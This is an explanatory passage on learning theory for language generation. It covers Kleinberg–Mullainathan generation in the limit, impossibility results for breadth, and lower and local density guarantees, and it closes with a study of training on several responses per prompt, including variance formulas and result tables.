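A cautious learner can use the lowest-numbered candidate that contains every number shown so far. After seeing 1, 2 and 3, it uses candidate 3 and produces 1,000. If candidate 3 is the target, the learner keeps producing multiples of 1,000 and makes no more mistakes. If the target is all the numbers, whatever it produces is acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed in this sense for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning a list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

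However, the learner can never be sure that the target is all the numbers, because any finite set of examples also fits one of the numbered candidates. If the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the cautious learner produces 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. These are all acceptable, but they make up a vanishing fraction of the target.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has the same tendency. It works with a chain of candidates, each contained in the one before. It keeps moving to smaller candidates because it can never determine whether the current one fits inside the target.

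### Why full breadth is impossible

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this retreat. They draw the examples at random from a distribution that gives every string in the target a nonzero probability. After training on n examples, the learner has a generator. The generator is consistent if every string it can produce is in the target and wasn't among the examples. It has breadth if it can produce every string in the target that wasn't among the examples. Kalavasis and colleagues require the probability of meeting each condition to approach 1 as n grows.

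They proved that no learner can meet both requirements when the examples don't allow it to identify the target, as in the number game. If a generator had exactly the right range, someone could identify the target by comparing what the generator can produce with each candidate. The proof requires a way to check whether the generator can produce a given string, which is possible for any generator that writes one token at a time. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a collection for which every generator fails, even without this condition.

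Allowing the generator to miss any finite number of strings doesn't help it achieve breadth if its range must eventually stop changing. Examples of unacceptable strings do help, because with enough strings labelled as inside or outside the target, the learner can eventually rule out every wrong candidate. Breadth then becomes possible for every countable list. Rejected responses can therefore give the learner information about the boundary that good examples can't. Kalavasis and colleagues take this result as evidence for the value of human feedback after pretraining.

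### Density as a measure of breadth

Kleinberg and Wei ask for a fraction of the target instead of all of it. They put the target's strings in a fixed order and measure what share of the first N strings the learner ever produces. The lower density is

lim inf (number of the first N strings that the learner produces) / N, as N → ∞.

The lower density of a set of whole numbers is the highest level that its share of the first N whole numbers stays above, give or take any small margin, once N is large enough. The even numbers have a lower density of 1/2, and the cautious learner's powers of ten have a lower density of zero.

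To do better, the learner has to return to broader candidates from time to time but eventually stop making invalid guesses. In the number game, it could guess from all the numbers each time an example rules out its current candidate. This happens only a few times if the target is candidate 3, so the learner makes few mistakes. If the target is all the numbers, examples keep ruling out its candidates, which gives it repeated chances to produce small numbers.

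Kleinberg and Wei developed a much more elaborate algorithm that guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable list. Later the same year, their paper *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2. Even a learner that knows the target can't always do better than this, because a string no longer counts as new once the adversary has shown it. For example, if the two sides take turns claiming the lowest unclaimed number, starting with the adversary at 1, the adversary gets the odd numbers and the learner gets the even ones.

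The limit of one half therefore comes from allowing the learner to produce only one string for each example. If the learner may produce C strings for each example, the limit is C/(C + 1), or 90% when C is 9.

The later paper also covers examples that leave out part of the target, as real training data does. If the examples have a lower density of α in the target, the learner can guarantee a lower density of α/2. With examples that cover 40% of the target, the learner could guarantee covering 20%.

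These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility results. Kalavasis and colleagues consider everything that a generator could produce at one moment, while Kleinberg and Wei count everything that a learner produces over an endless run, during which it keeps seeing new examples. A learner can therefore produce half of the target over the whole run even if its range is narrow at many individual moments. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for some lists of candidate languages, a learner that must name the language it is using has to repeatedly name languages that cover arbitrarily small fractions of the target. A deployed language model with fixed weights is more like one moment of such a run, so the guarantee of one half doesn't apply to it.

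### Gaps in the coverage

A learner's output can also have a high density and still miss whole regions of the target. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives the example of the set of all whole numbers except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k. Only about 210 of the first million numbers are missing, and the set's density is 1, but the gaps get longer without limit. If nearby numbers represent similar texts, a long gap could be a topic or style that the learner never uses.

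They therefore measure the share that the learner produces in every long interval, wherever it starts. The set with gaps scores zero on this local measure, known as lower Banach density. They found lists of candidates for which every learner that eventually stops making mistakes also scores zero. A local density of one half is still achievable if the list is simple enough to be emptied in a finite number of rounds, where each round removes every language that the other remaining candidates don't approach as a limit. In the number game, the first round removes all the numbered candidates and the second removes the set of all numbers.

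Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, worked out the best possible local density for each target when the strings lie along a line. It can be anything from zero to one half, and a single learner can achieve the best value for every target on the list. When strings have two or more coordinates, as embeddings do, a single learner can't always do this. It may have to cover one target less well to cover another as well as possible, so its designer has to decide which targets matter more.

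The definitions differ as follows.

| Measure | Strings that count | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full breadth | All that the generator could produce at one moment | Every unseen string in the target | Impossible if the learner can't identify the target |
| Approximate breadth | The same | All but finitely many strings in the target | Also impossible then, if the range must stop changing |
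| Lower density | All that the learner ever produces | A share of the first N strings, for large N | One half for every countable list |
| Local density, along a line | The same | A share of every long interval | From zero to one half, depending on the list and target |

### Noise, quality and probability

The basic game assumes that every example is acceptable. Suppose the target is candidate 3 and the adversary shows the number 7 by mistake. The cautious learner then permanently abandons candidate 3 and moves to candidate 7, where every number above 7 is a multiple of ten million. Kleinberg and Wei cite work by Bai and colleagues that found strong limits on breadth even when only finitely many examples are wrong.

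The game also has no grades of quality, so an excellent bakery name counts the same as a barely usable one. "Golden Loaf" and "The Golden Loaf" count as two separate strings. A name that appears once in an endless run adds as much to density as one that appears in every other response, so a high density doesn't rule out mode collapse in the sense of very uneven probabilities. The rules also set no limit on how many mistakes the learner can make before it succeeds.

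### Training on several responses per prompt

In practice, a trainer can show a model more of the acceptable set by including several responses to the same prompt. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, studied when this is worthwhile. Their method, multi-response training, uses K responses to each of N prompts. The average training loss is an estimate based on this sample, and its variance for a fixed model is

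V_prompt / N + V_response / (N × K),

where V_prompt measures how much the loss varies between prompts and V_response how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. If a new prompt with one response costs no more than another response to an old prompt, the trainer should therefore get new prompts.

Responses are often cheaper, because a model can write them. If a prompt costs c times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt on a fixed budget is

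K = √(c × V_response / V_prompt).

Amin and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two variances for four datasets, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one or two randomly chosen responses per prompt. They measured the loss on held-out responses, which is lower when the model gives those responses a higher probability.

| Dataset | V_response / V_prompt | Best K if c = 10 | Loss with one response | Loss with two |
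|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.102 | 3.3 | 0.792 | 0.712 |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 2.7 | 1.556 | 1.515 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.136 | 1.2 | 1.052 | 1.038 |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.893 |

The two datasets with the most variation between responses gained the most, as the formula predicts. On Gold, the researchers also tried up to 16 responses per prompt with seven models. The loss fell each time they added responses, by 0.071 to 0.161 in total. By one measure, the models' own answers also generally moved closer to the held-out ones, but this improvement levelled off at around 8 to 16 responses.

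Using two responses per prompt also doubles the number of training pairs, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Another experiment compared a single pair per task with three ways of using four pairs. The single pair gave a loss of 1.691. Four paraphrases of the prompt with similar responses gave 1.630, one prompt with four responses gave 1.622, and four paraphrases, each with a different response, gave 1.616. Paraphrases with similar responses thus gave most of the improvement over a single pair, and varying the responses added a little more. A large dataset that contains many phrasings of the same request may already provide much of the benefit.

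The choice of responses matters as well as the number. When Amin and colleagues kept the responses with the highest reward-model scores instead of random ones, the trained model's answers earned higher rewards but were the least varied, and the model fitted the held-out responses worst. Random selection preserves the proportions in the candidate pool, so it also preserves the pool's mistakes and habits.
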